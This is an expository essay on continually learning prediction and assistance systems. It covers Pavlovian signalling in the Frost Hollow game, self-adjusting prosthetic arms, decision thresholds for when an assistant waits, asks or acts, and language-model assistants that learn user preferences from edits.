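Suppose three features cover the time before an interruption, all the weights start at zero, α is 0.1, and γ and λ are both 0.9. The weights stay at zero until the judge interrupts, when the error is 1. The trace is then 1 for the third feature, 0.81 for the second and 0.66 for the first, so one interruption raises their weights to 0.1, 0.081 and 0.066. With λ at 0, only the third weight would change, and the first would stay at zero until the third interruption. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of features, so a small device can update its prediction many times a second.

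### From prediction to warning

Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a bell because food usually followed. The response was fixed, and learning only changed its timing. Engineers imitate this with Pavlovian control, in which a machine makes a fixed response whenever a learned prediction crosses a threshold. Pilarski and colleagues define Pavlovian signalling as the case where that response is a signal to a partner who makes decisions.

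The machine learns the prediction, but its designer chooses the event, the discount, the threshold and the signal. The partner doesn't need to know these settings, and can learn from experience what tends to follow a buzz. *LIMIT* (2023) describes a more ambitious system whose interface learns how to signal. For example, it might have the location of a person's phone and need to find signals that lead them there. Such an interface could convey more, but the person would have to interpret signals whose meaning was still changing.

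### Two machines in the Frost Hollow

Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Alberta tested Pavlovian signalling in a game called the Frost Hollow. The player stands in a sunny spot to collect heat, and a full store of heat earns a point. A cold wind blows from time to time, and a player without shelter loses all the heat collected. Shelter is some steps away, so the player has to leave before the wind starts.

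In the two-machine version, the game is played on a line of seven positions, with the sun in the middle and shelter at both ends. One program, the control agent, moves the player. It receives the player's position, the heat collected and whether the wind is blowing, but cannot track time. The other program, the co-agent, receives only whether the wind is blowing. It has an internal clock and can send the control agent one bit, either a warning or no warning. The wind follows one of three schedules: fixed, random within limits, or drifting, where each interval differs slightly from the one before.

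The accumulation co-agents used a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 2.05. The threshold is higher than the wristband's because each gust lasts two steps and all later gusts add to the prediction. On the fixed schedule, with a gust every ten steps, an accurate prediction is 1.91 at five steps before the wind and 2.13 at four. The warning therefore starts four steps ahead, which leaves enough time for the three moves to shelter.

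Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022) report in *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* that a control agent with no co-agent earned nothing. With a co-agent, almost every combination earned points on all three schedules. The maximum on the fixed schedule was 50 points per 1,000-step episode. The best combinations did about as well as control agents paired with an "oracle" that had access to the time of the next gust. The co-agent learned its prediction in under 500 steps, or half an episode, but the control agent needed 200 to 600 episodes of learning how to respond to the warnings before it earned reward.

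The choice of clock mattered mainly when the wind was irregular. A clock that restarted after every gust worked on all three schedules. A clock that ran at a steady rate worked just as well on the fixed schedule, where its period matched the wind's, but was useless on the other two. A designer therefore has to decide which event should reset the clock. The wristband, for example, might work better if it counted from the start of the lawyer's latest point rather than from the last interruption.

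Some co-agents had no clock, only one feature that was always on. Their predictions moved in the wrong direction, with the accumulation prediction falling as a gust approached. With α at 0.1, they still earned about as much as the others. The control agent could use the bit as long as it changed at a useful moment, even if it didn't mean what the designers intended. Pilarski and colleagues conclude that a more accurate prediction is not necessarily a more useful one. But the co-agents without a clock were less reliable with α at 0.01, where the accumulation version earned about 30 points per episode on the fixed schedule and almost none on the other schedules.

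Warnings could also hurt performance. In an easier version of the game on the fixed schedule, the player could collect enough heat for a point between two gusts. The control agent learned to do this without a co-agent, by going to the sunny spot and staying there. When the researchers added the oracle, the control agent did worse, even though the warnings were perfectly accurate. The researchers suggest that the agent had to learn to ignore information it didn't need, which is harder than never receiving it.

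The starting weights, which set every prediction to zero, determined what kind of mistakes a co-agent made early on. For an accumulation prediction, zero means that no wind is coming, so the co-agent missed the first gusts and warned consistently only after about 200 steps. For a countdown, zero means that the wind is about to start, so the co-agent warned continuously at first and began to give all-clears after roughly 100 steps. A person might judge the first co-agent useless and the second a nuisance before either had learned anything.

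### A person in the Frost Hollow

Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, replaced the control agent with a person in a virtual-reality headset. The player stood in a small warm circle at the centre of a winter clearing. His heat gauge took about 27 seconds to fill, and he could then score a point by raising a hand controller above his head. The wind blew for 4 seconds at a time, about every 20 seconds at first, and a fifth of a second in it emptied the gauge. He therefore had to get out of the wind's way before it arrived, at least once for every point.

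The controller in his left hand vibrated while the wind blew, and the one in his right hand vibrated when the agent predicted wind. To make it hard to keep time unaided, the researchers added birdsong and wind noises at misleading moments and showed the gauge only when it was nearly full.

The two agents used the same algorithm, discount and threshold, and differed only in how they represented time. Each had a clock of 40 features that restarted when a gust of wind ended. Every feature in the fine clock lasted half a second, while those in the coarse clock grew longer as time passed. With the settings used, the first coarse feature lasted about a tenth of a second, and the last began about 15 seconds after a gust ended and stayed on until the next gust was over.

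The participant completed ten sessions over a month. Each session had nine five-minute trials in random order, pairing each of the three wind schedules with the fine clock, the coarse clock and no agent. The agents began every trial with their weights at zero, so he worked with an agent learning from scratch 60 times.

| Measure | Fixed schedule | Drifting schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
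| Points banked | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time caught in the wind | Less with either agent than alone | No significant difference | Less with the coarse clock than with the fine clock or alone |
| Heat collected | No significant difference | Less with the coarse clock than with the fine clock | Less with the coarse clock than with the fine clock |

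On the random schedule, the coarse-clock agent made the participant more cautious. He got caught in the wind less but also spent less time in the sun, and his score stayed about the same. The benefit was clearest on the fixed schedule, where either agent helped him avoid the wind without giving up heat.

The agents differed much more in how soon they became useful. Brenneis and colleagues counted a warning as useful if it came at least 0.89 seconds before the wind, the time the participant needed to get clear once he was moving. This standard is generous because it leaves out his reaction time. On the fixed schedule, the coarse-clock agent met it reliably after two gusts, and the fine-clock agent only after six or seven. A five-minute trial contained roughly 15 gusts, so the fine-clock agent was unreliable for much of it.

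The difference comes from the third line of the update, which mainly changes the weights of features that have recently been on. A four-second gust spans eight of the fine clock's features, each on for half a second, so their weights rise slowly. The coarse clock's last feature can be on for the whole gust and receive all the corrections. The coarse clock also works better when a gust comes late, because the same long feature still covers that time. By then the fine clock has reached features that have never been on before, so their weights are still zero. However, the fine clock's prediction eventually becomes more accurate.

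With the coarse-clock agent, the participant nearly always waited for the warning before he left the warm circle, and on the fixed schedule he did so from the second or third gust. With the fine-clock agent on the same schedule, he relied on his own counting. He "raced" the wind 14 times, staying after a warning to fill the gauge and bank a point, and 13 of those were with the coarse-clock agent.

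The racing may have been a sign of trust, since he wrote that once he trusted the agent he could let his mind wander. But the coarse-clock agent, unlike the fine-clock agent, also warned him earlier than necessary, which left him time to race. He also used the warnings in ways that his movements don't reveal. When the fine-clock agent's warnings came too late to act on, he used them as a "checksum" for his own count. This may explain why the wind caught him less often with that agent than without one, even though he left before its warnings came.

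The only participant was a member of the study team, because pandemic restrictions prevented the researchers from recruiting outsiders as planned. They hid the order of the trials from him and kept him out of the analysis until it was complete, but he knew the learning algorithms in depth, and few users would have thought of the checksum. The study also did not measure trust directly. Its results suggest hypotheses for other researchers to test but do not establish anything about people in general.

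One of these leads is that the best signal may depend on who receives it. Co-agents with the fine clock did as well as the others or better when their partner was another machine, but the person did better with the coarse clock. Engineers usually tune a predictor for its accuracy after long training, so they may choose the wrong one for a person who has to work with it from the first minute.

The threshold involves a similar trade-off. Brenneis and colleagues chose it to suit the agents' performance late in a trial. They note that a lower threshold would probably have made the fine-clock agent useful sooner, but would also lengthen the warnings once the agent had learned. A designer could start with a low threshold and raise it over time. But the participant could race the wind only because he had learned how long after a warning it would arrive, and he would have to keep relearning this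 delay as the threshold changed.

### Warnings that remove their own evidence

The wind in the Frost Hollow blows whether or not anyone takes shelter, so the agent always finds out whether its prediction was right. But many useful warnings let the user prevent the predicted event. If the wristband buzzes and the lawyer finishes her point in time, the judge doesn't interrupt, so the algorithm lowers its prediction. If the prediction starts at 1 and each success lowers it by a tenth of its current value, it falls to 0.48 after seven successes. That is below the wristband's threshold, so the wristband stays silent and the judge interrupts.

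*Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (Parker, Dawson and Pilarski, 2023) studied this problem with a robot arm that had to swing from side to side without touching the walls around it. The operator faced away and heard white noise through headphones, so a warning sound was the only guide. In an earlier experiment with the same task, Parker and others trained the predictions first and then froze them, because a system that kept learning soon forgot where the walls were once the arm avoided them. Freezing the predictions prevented this forgetting, but it also meant the system could not learn during use.

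TD(λ) learns what follows from the arm's actual movements, and an arm that turns back in time never hits the wall. An off-policy algorithm can instead learn what would happen if the arm did something else, such as continuing in the same direction. In tests where a program steered the arm, it hit the walls more often with the off-policy algorithm than with ordinary TD(λ) at λ = 0.9, although the researchers had expected the off-policy algorithm to work. That algorithm used a separate prediction for each direction of movement, so each prediction was learned from less data.

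A simpler change worked better. The arm kept learning about its present position, but the warning used the prediction for a position slightly further ahead. Because the arm turned back before it reached that position, the prediction there did not fade. With a look-ahead of two features, the program-steered arm touched each wall only once. A human operator was less regular and took time to react, and even with a look-ahead of four features, one of the operator's trials of 50 back-and-forth movements included a late contact. This experiment also had only one human participant.

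But if someone moved the walls outwards, an arm that never forgot would keep warning about places that had become safe. Parker and colleagues point out that the system could correct this if the person ignored a warning and nothing happened. Likewise, the lawyer would sometimes have to keep talking after a buzz for the wristband to learn that a judge had become more patient.

### How much early mistakes cost

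The pilot participant wrote that he came to trust an agent quickly "when it learned fast". From this and his behaviour, Brenneis and colleagues suggest that fast learning may matter more for trust than final accuracy. The participant also wrote that counting was tedious and that he thought he stopped doing it sooner than he should have. Sometimes he realised in a panic that he had not been counting, and then the warning came in time. Some of his early reliance on the agents may therefore have come from boredom rather than evidence that they worked.

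The largest follow-up is a 16-person experiment in the doctoral thesis *Learning to Partner* (Parker, 2024). Able-bodied participants wore a robotic hand controlled by their forearm muscles and used it to move flexible cups across a table without crushing them. Everyone first did the task without warnings. In the second trial, half the participants heard a sound when the force on the hand passed a fixed threshold. The other half heard it when a learned prediction of that force passed the same threshold. This second group got no warnings at first, because the algorithm needed data from a crushed cup before it could predict one. The researchers asked participants to crush the cup on purpose in about one movement in five, which also gave the algorithm examples to learn from.

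Participants with the fixed warning moved the cups faster. Those with the learned warning spent a smaller share of their time on grasping and releasing, the riskiest parts of the task, which Parker interprets as a modest sign of confidence. In interviews they said they noticed the early misses, but most did not dwell on them and commented on the later improvement. Participants who blamed the hand complained that it was hard to control, not about its warnings. The University of Alberta's *Can you really collaborate with a robot?* (2024) reports that users preferred the learning hand even though it guided them less well. Parker suspects that watching it improve gave them confidence.

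This result is evidence against a simple rule that early errors destroy trust. However, each participant heard only one kind of warning, so nobody compared the two directly, and crushing a plastic cup does little harm. People may be less forgiving when a wristband fails in front of a judge. They may also forgive mistakes more easily when they can tell that the machine is learning. In the thesis, participants with learned warnings were more confident in their guesses about which kind they had.

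Research on other machines suggests that early impressions can change. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people could adjust a trust rating at any point while a robot made four grasps, and most waited until the last grasp to do so. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot. After their first use, trust had risen for 49% and fallen for 17%. After extended use, it had risen for 39% and fallen for 37%. Neither study tested a machine that learned from its user during the task, so the machines' abilities stayed much the same while people learned about them.

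As of late 2026, no larger study of people working with this kind of learning predictor appears to have followed. Brenneis and colleagues proposed two additions that would make such a study more informative. The first is a comparison with an agent trained in advance, to separate the effect of receiving warnings from the effect of working with a partner that is still learning. The second is an optional extra task that demands concentration. Participants could do it only if they left the timekeeping to the agent, so the time they spent on it would measure trust more directly than their movements do.

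## When a learning assistant should wait, suggest or act

A warning leaves every decision to the person who receives it. An assistant that can also act on its predictions needs a rule for choosing between acting, asking first and doing nothing. Suppose the lawyer's draft cites a case that a higher court has since overruled, and her assistant could rewrite the paragraph. She would usually want it to, but she may have cited the case to explain how the law changed.

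### Three options and two thresholds

A rule for this choice comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who wanted to combine the two approaches that Shneiderman and Maes had debated. The system first estimates p, the probability that the user wants a particular action. It then works out how good each option would be on average:

expected utility = p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted)

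Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. For the overruled case, the numbers might be as follows.

| Option | If she wants the rewrite | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the paragraph | 1 | 0 |
| Ask her first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 |

A wanted rewrite is the best outcome, and asking first makes it slightly worse because the question takes time. An unnecessary question is worse for her than silence but much better than an unwanted rewrite. If p is 0.6, rewriting is worth 0.6, waiting 0.64 and asking 0.76, so the assistant should ask. It should wait when p is below about 0.43, ask when p is between about 0.43 and 0.78, and act when p is higher. If it couldn't ask, it should wait when p is below 0.625 and act when p is above that.

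A system doesn't have to do this calculation each time. Horvitz notes that designers or users can choose the two thresholds directly, and that any choice implies some set of utilities. A lawyer who allows rewrites only above 0.95 in effect assigns a low utility to unwanted ones.

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an addition to Microsoft Outlook that helped people turn emails into appointments. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text how likely they were to want the calendar. Its first training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether to help, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it couldn't identify a date, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month. The lawyer's assistant could likewise do less, marking the overruled case without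 changing the paragraph.

The timing of an offer mattered too. People wanted to read a message before they accepted help with it, and longer messages took them longer to read, up to a limit. LookOut therefore delayed its offers according to the length of the message, and it could learn an individual user's timing by observing that user.

LookOut also kept learning about its user's aims. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored the message as a relevant example, and it retrained on a schedule the user could set. Horvitz does not compare people working with and without LookOut, so the paper provides stronger support for the rule's logic than for its practical benefit.

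That logic depends on an accurate p, because an overconfident assistant skips the question when asking would help most. If the assistant estimates p at 0.8 in situations where the lawyer wants a rewrite only half the time, it will act, for an average utility of 0.5, when asking would have given 0.75.

Designers still seem to neglect the option of having the assistant ask the user. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes a review of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. In the most common designs, the AI contributed at a fixed point, either before or after the person did. Designs in which the AI started a dialogue were less common.

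### Agents that learn by watching

Before her debates with Shneiderman, Maes had built agents with two thresholds. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes one agent for email and another for a shared calendar. Each started with very little knowledge and learned mainly by recording what its user did in each situation.

When a new message arrives, the email agent compares it with the stored ones on features such as the sender, the other recipients and the words in the subject line. Features that have predicted the user's actions well in the past count for more. The agent then finds the five most similar cases and predicts the action with the most support among them, giving closer cases more weight. It also calculates a confidence:

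confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × n/5

Here n₁ is the number of close cases in which the user took the predicted action, and d₁ is the distance to the nearest of them. n₂ and d₂ are the corresponding values for cases with other actions, except that n₂ counts as 1 when no close case involved another action. The total number of cases close enough to count is n. If every case in the agent's memory has the same action, the term in brackets is 1.

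Suppose a court clerk emails the lawyer. Of the five most similar earlier messages, the lawyer filed four under "hearings", the nearest at distance 2, and answered the fifth, at distance 4. The confidence is (1 − 0.5/4) × 5/5, or about 0.88. If the agent is new and remembers only two cases, both similar messages that the lawyer filed, the confidence is 1 × 2/5, or 0.4. The formula therefore keeps confidence low when an agent has little experience, even if all its cases agree.

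The agent makes a suggestion when its confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, and acts without asking when its confidence is above the higher "do-it" threshold. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, it would file the clerk's message in the first case and only suggest filing it in the second. The user sets both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so the lawyer could require more confidence for deleting a message than for filing one. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, Kozierok and Maes (1993) add that a user could let the calendar agent answer an invitation alone only if the meeting is far enough away to leave time to correct a mistake.

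Unlike Horvitz's p, this confidence is not a probability. A score of 0.88 doesn't mean the agent is right 88% of the time, so a new user has no basis for choosing a threshold. Maes and Kozierok address this by showing users a chart of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, with its confidence in each. The user can then set the do-it threshold above the confidence scores of most of the mistakes.

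People can probably answer "May it do this without asking?" more easily than they can assign utilities to six outcomes. But a threshold the user sets once stays the same when she is in a hurry or concentrating on something else, while a system that calculates utilities can take both into account.

These agents could also explain their decisions in terms users understood, by pointing to similar past cases. When the calendar agent made a mistake, it asked whether it had rated the importance of a person or topic incorrectly, and adjusted its ratings. Once its memory was full, it deleted its oldest examples, which kept the memory small and helped the agent adapt to changes in the user's habits.

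Kozierok and Maes tested seven calendar agents on several months of simulated meeting requests and responses. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, and almost all of their wrong ones had low confidence. However, Kozierok and Maes had given each simulated person consistent preferences. They expected real users to be less consistent and the agents to need longer to learn. The result therefore shows that the method can learn stable habits, which is the easier part of the problem.

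### An arm that reorders its functions

The wearer of a powered prosthetic arm faces the same three options many times a minute, with much less time to consider a question. A common control system lets the wearer move one joint at a time with muscle signals, and switch to the next joint on a fixed list with a separate signal. To drink a cup of coffee, the wearer selects the hand, opens it, moves it around the cup and closes it. The wearer then has to switch to the elbow to lift and lower the cup, and back to the hand to let go.

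Suppose the list runs from shoulder to elbow, wrist rotation, wrist flexion and hand, and then starts again. Getting from the elbow to the hand takes three switches, and getting back takes two. Clinicians often shorten the list to make the arm easier to use, but the wearer then loses some of the arm's functions.

In adaptive switching, the arm reorders the list of joints. It learns one general value function for each joint, with a signal that is 1 while the joint is moving and 0 otherwise. When the wearer next switches, the arm offers the joint with the highest prediction first. If the predictions are right, going from elbow to hand and back takes two switches instead of five. This is a form of suggestion because the wearer still decides when to switch and can reject the offered joint by switching again.

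Edwards, Dawson and colleagues tested this in a series of case studies in *Application of real-time machine learning to myoelectric prosthesis control* (2016). One participant with an amputation and one without performed a simple task with a robot arm in three-minute trials. Several people without amputations also did a modified version of Box and Blocks, a standard test of hand function. Participants had to switch fewer times than with the fixed list. The time savings were clearest for people already experienced with muscle control.

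This difference may arise because a changing list is harder to learn. The wearer can memorise that the hand is three switches away in a fixed list, but with an adaptive list they have to listen for the sound that identifies each joint or trust that the arm has selected the right one. Shneiderman had accepted adaptation beneath the surface only if users could still predict what the software would do, and prediction is somewhat harder when the list changes its order.

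### An arm that switches by itself

Even with a perfectly ordered list, the user must switch once for every change of joint. In *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch Between the Functions*, Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski (2016) removed some of these manual switches by letting the arm switch by itself, while adaptive switching still ordered the list.

The arm learns to predict what would happen if it switched joints now. The signal it predicts is 1 if the wearer then moves the new joint and 0 if the wearer switches back to the old one. The discount stays at 1 until the wearer moves, so delay doesn't reduce the prediction. The prediction is in effect an estimate of the probability that the wearer would accept the switch. This estimate plays the same role as p in Horvitz's rule, and the arm switches when the estimate passes a fixed threshold.

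The wearer never has to rate anything, because the arm treats carrying on as approval and switching back as a correction. It can also learn from the wearer's own switches before it makes any itself.

With the settings Edwards and colleagues used, each result moves the prediction roughly a tenth of the way towards 1 or 0. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the prediction starts at 0. After the wearer switches to a new joint seven times in the same situation, the prediction is 0.52 and the arm begins to switch by itself. One correction lowers the prediction to 0.47, and the arm stops doing so. After 50 accepted switches, the prediction is 0.99 and the wearer has to correct the arm seven times to stop it. A long-established switch therefore takes more corrections to remove than a recent one. This is useful when the wearer makes a mistake, but it is annoying when the task has changed.

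If the algorithm counts movement as approval, it could record an unwanted switch as an accepted one. The wearer may still be tensing a muscle to bend the elbow when the arm switches to the hand, and that signal will then move the hand instead. A cue just before the switch would give the wearer time to relax the muscle.

In the first of two experiments, the arm learned to switch during a simple task and unlearned this after the task changed. The participant used a game controller, so this experiment didn't test noisy muscle signals. In the second, one able-bodied person used muscle signals to do a three-minute task. Autonomous switching reduced the number of manual switches and the time spent switching compared with the fixed list. A touch cue significantly improved its performance.

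These results are encouraging, but they come from very few people. *Adaptive and Autonomous Switching* (Edwards, 2016), the thesis that contains both sets of studies, also reports a later experiment with three participants. The thesis concludes that autonomous switching reduces manual switching, but the predictions that trigger a switch still need to be more accurate.

Sherstan and colleagues (2015) avoided the need for a decision to switch. In their system, as Pilarski and colleagues describe it, the user controls one joint while a program learns to predict the joint angles and moves the arm alongside the user. Pilarski and colleagues compare this to two people carrying a sofa. When the person in front starts to turn left, the one behind swings the other end round without waiting for instructions or asking permission. This works because each adjustment is small and the other person can feel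 it at once. The method suits movements that can be stopped halfway, but not actions such as sending an email.

### Training an arm with rewards

In all these systems, the arm learned by predicting what the user would do. A user could instead reward the arm for good movements and punish it for bad ones, which would let it learn something the user had never shown it.

Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, tried this with a small humanoid robot in place of a prosthesis. Its right arm bent and straightened in a fixed pattern, and its left elbow had to learn to follow. The only participant, a healthy 28-year-old man, flexed his wrist in time with the movement to provide a control signal. He could also press one key to give the robot a reward of 1 and another to give it a punishment of −0.5.

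The robot learned through an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses each movement and the critic predicts future reward. If a movement turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. In one run that combined the participant's rewards with automatic ones for staying close to the target, the robot took about 15,000 steps, or roughly seven and a half minutes, to learn to follow the target well.

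The robot did worst when it learned from the participant's rewards alone. Adding those rewards to a simple automatic reward seemed to help, but the evidence is weak because it partly compares runs with the participant to simulations. A more detailed automatic reward, which fell as the error increased, also improved on the simple one. A better automatic reward may therefore be able to supply much of the information the participant added. Such a reward isn't always available, since a prosthesis has no program that can determine where its wearer wants it to go.

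The method was also tiring because the participant had to watch, control and judge the robot at the same time. A lapse of attention could produce a misleading reward. The robot chose a new movement about 33 times a second, so if a person takes two-thirds of a second to react, the reward arrives about 20 movements late. The algorithm therefore has to spread the credit over many movements, including some that came after the one the person liked.

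Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, repeated the task with 13 people and a simulated robot. Each participant worked under three conditions, giving only control signals, only rewards, or both. The robot performed about equally well in all three. People tended to give fewer rewards when they also had to control the robot, but the difference in totals was not statistically significant. They largely stopped giving feedback when the target arm began to move and they had to adjust their own muscles, so the robot got the least feedback during changes of position, the hardest part of the task.

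Some participants gave more than 400 rewards and punishments in about five minutes, while others gave far fewer. An algorithm can't treat silence from both groups the same way, because silence may mean that something is wrong if the teacher usually gives frequent feedback, but means almost nothing if the teacher rarely gives any.

The robot could learn the 2017 task from the automatic reward alone, so it couldn't show whether human rewards are worth the effort. The experiments so far favour signals that people give anyway, such as the next joint they move. Explicit rewards are more useful where ordinary behaviour contains no correction, for instance when a wearer cannot demonstrate a smoother movement.

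### How the users changed

According to Pilarski and colleagues, people who used autonomous switching came to anticipate the arm's switches and often moved the next joint before they heard the cue. Users also reported trusting the arm more as they became familiar with it. They switched manually less often in parts of the task where its predictions were almost always right, which Pilarski and colleagues take as a sign that users felt less need to monitor it. That is plausible, but users would also switch manually less often if they were watching closely and found nothing to correct.

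Users who understood how the arm learned tended to act in ways that taught it faster. The arm's measured performance therefore depends partly on how well the user teaches it, and experienced users in a research laboratory may get better results than a new wearer would.

These habits are a form of communicative capital, and they save time as long as the arm switches when the wearer expects. Suppose a wearer always starts closing the hand just before the arm is due to switch to it. If the arm doesn't switch, the same muscle signal bends the elbow and spills the coffee. Anticipation can also reinforce itself. The wearer moves the new joint at once because the arm usually switches there, and the algorithm counts this as approval and becomes more confident. It is then hard to tell whether the arm has learned what the wearer wants or the wearer has adapted to the arm.

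Users also change in ways unrelated to learning. Muscle signals vary as electrodes move and muscles tire, so a controller that worked in the morning may be less accurate by the afternoon. *(Un)supervised (Co)adaptation via Incremental Learning for Myoelectric Control* reviews ways for a controller to keep learning as this happens. Nowak and co-workers studied one approach with a man who used a prosthetic hand. They updated the controller in small steps, only when it needed adjustment, and gave him increasingly difficult tasks. By the end he could reliably use four hand actions to do all the required tasks, and he was more satisfied with the hand. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the updates rather than his training, but it offers an alternative to constant learning, with the advantage that a prosthesis is easier to predict when it changes only at times the user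 knows about.

### Copilots for brain signals and bionic hands

More recent systems give the machine a larger part in the movement itself. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested such a system with three people without motor impairments and one with paralysis. Participants wore a cap that recorded electrical activity from the scalp. A decoder turned these signals into movements of a cursor or robot arm, and an AI "copilot" helped steer it towards the likely goal. With the copilot, the participant with paralysis hit targets on a screen at 3.9 times the previous rate and could use the robot arm to move blocks to chosen places, which this participant could not do without it.

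The decoder adapted to its user, but the researchers prepared the copilots in advance, and the copilots did not keep learning from the user. This design suited the tasks because they offered only a few possible targets. At home, someone might reach towards a cup to push it aside, and a copilot that always helps people grasp cups would get in the way. It would need either to learn from such cases or to give the user an easy way to refuse its help.

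Marshall Trout, Jacob George and colleagues (2025) at the University of Utah divided control of a prosthetic hand more finely between the wearer and an AI. They added proximity and pressure sensors to a commercial hand. The AI moved each finger until it touched the object, while the wearer controlled the grasp with muscle signals, and the hand continuously blended the two sets of commands. People held objects more securely and precisely, with less mental effort. Here too, the researchers trained the AI before anyone used the hand.

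These copilots appear to give larger and clearer benefits than the Alberta group's learning arms, but they show how much a well-prepared machine can add when the kind of goal is known in advance. The studies of the learning arms show instead that a machine can learn a particular person's habits during use, and later unlearn them.

### What moves the thresholds

Both fixed and learning systems need different thresholds in different situations. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that waiting does more harm when the user is in a hurry. The rows below show how much such changes matter in the example of the overruled case. Each row changes one utility from the original table.

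| What changes | Utility | The assistant asks when p is | It acts when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As before | 0.43 to 0.78 | Above 0.78 |
| The lawyer is rushed, so failing to help costs more | Wanted but waits: 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.30 to 0.78 | Above 0.78 |
| She is concentrating, so a needless question costs more | Unwanted question: 0.7 → 0.5 | 0.56 to 0.71 | Above 0.71 |
| An unwanted rewrite does lasting damage | Unwanted rewrite: 0 → −1 | 0.43 to 0.89 | Above 0.89 |
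| She can undo a rewrite with one key | Unwanted rewrite: 0 → 0.6 | Never | Above 0.40 |

The last two rows show the effect of errors and of undoing them. If a mistake would reach the court, the assistant should keep asking until it is almost 90% sure, but if the lawyer can see the change and reverse it immediately, the assistant can act when it is less than half sure and has no reason to ask at all. A good undo function therefore makes it safe for an assistant to take more initiative, even if its predictions don't improve. In the third row, where questions are more of a burden, the assistant should ask less often. Less obviously, it should also act on slightly weaker evidence, because checking first is less worthwhile.

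Sometimes waiting is risky enough to justify acting without permission. Pilarski and colleagues mention a robotic walking aid that adjusts how much control its user has, and in some situations takes over the speed to keep the user safe. Taking over can be justified here because a fall is much harder to undo than an unwanted change of pace.

Under Horvitz's rule, the system has to discover what the user wants but can look up her utilities. Both change as the user adapts. As the lawyer comes to trust her assistant, she accepts more of its rewrites, so its estimate of p rises. She also checks them less carefully, so she may not notice a bad one until the brief is in front of the judge. The last row of the table then no longer describes her situation, because the undo key can't help her. The utility of an unwanted rewrite falls from 0.6 back towards 0 or below, and the threshold for acting should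 rise from 0.40 to 0.78 or more. An assistant with a fixed threshold would instead act more often as its mistakes became harder to catch. It could watch for signs that she has stopped checking, such as rewrites that she accepts without opening, and go back to asking.

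## Language-model assistants that keep learning from their users

The learning arms adjusted a small number of weights after every movement. A language model has billions of weights and takes far more computation to retrain, so most assistants' weights stay frozen after release. A user's correction lasts only as long as the conversation, unless another part of the system saves it.

Suppose a lawyer deletes "It is respectfully submitted that" from the start of a paragraph for the third time this week. To begin the next draft differently, the system has to record the deletion, work out what she objected to, store the answer and use it when she starts another brief. Somebody also has to check that her drafts are improving, which is difficult when the main evidence is fewer complaints.

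### What users' responses reveal

An edit like hers gives the system more information than a click on "accept" or "reject", and messages fall somewhere in between. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify user messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In another 27%, the user tried again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail, and in 5% the user repeated the request without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

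After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages contained feedback, so long conversations include many corrections. But a user who moves on without comment may be satisfied or may have given up. *WildReward* (2026) grades users' reactions on a five-point scale. A message such as "Okay, next question" shows no clear attitude and gets a 3, but the grader may substitute its own opinion of the assistant's answer for the user's, raising the grade to 4 if the answer looks good or lowering it to 1 if the answer is misleading.

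*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, learning only from clear corrections. It trains an add-on to a model using replies from a simulated user, and skips the update whenever the user accepts a response without further correction.

### Notes and written preferences

The simplest place to store a correction is in text. The system saves past edits or facts about the user, searches them when a new request arrives, and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. It can also infer a short description of what the user prefers and save that instead of the raw examples. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, compared the two approaches, using GPT-4 with its weights frozen. Their method, CIPHER, repeats four steps:

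1. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier documents, up to five of them.
2. The language model merges the preferences stored with those documents into one description, such as "concise, bullet points, clear subheadings".
3. The assistant writes a draft that follows the description.
4. The user edits the draft. If the edits are small, the system stores the same description with the new document. If they are large, the model infers a preference that would explain them, and the system stores that instead.

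Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents for each of two tasks, summarising and writing emails. A second copy of GPT-4 played the user, whose preferences depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful story for news articles. The assistant was not told which kind of document it had. The table gives the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

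| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, inferred early and then fixed | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, revised throughout | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits, added to the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

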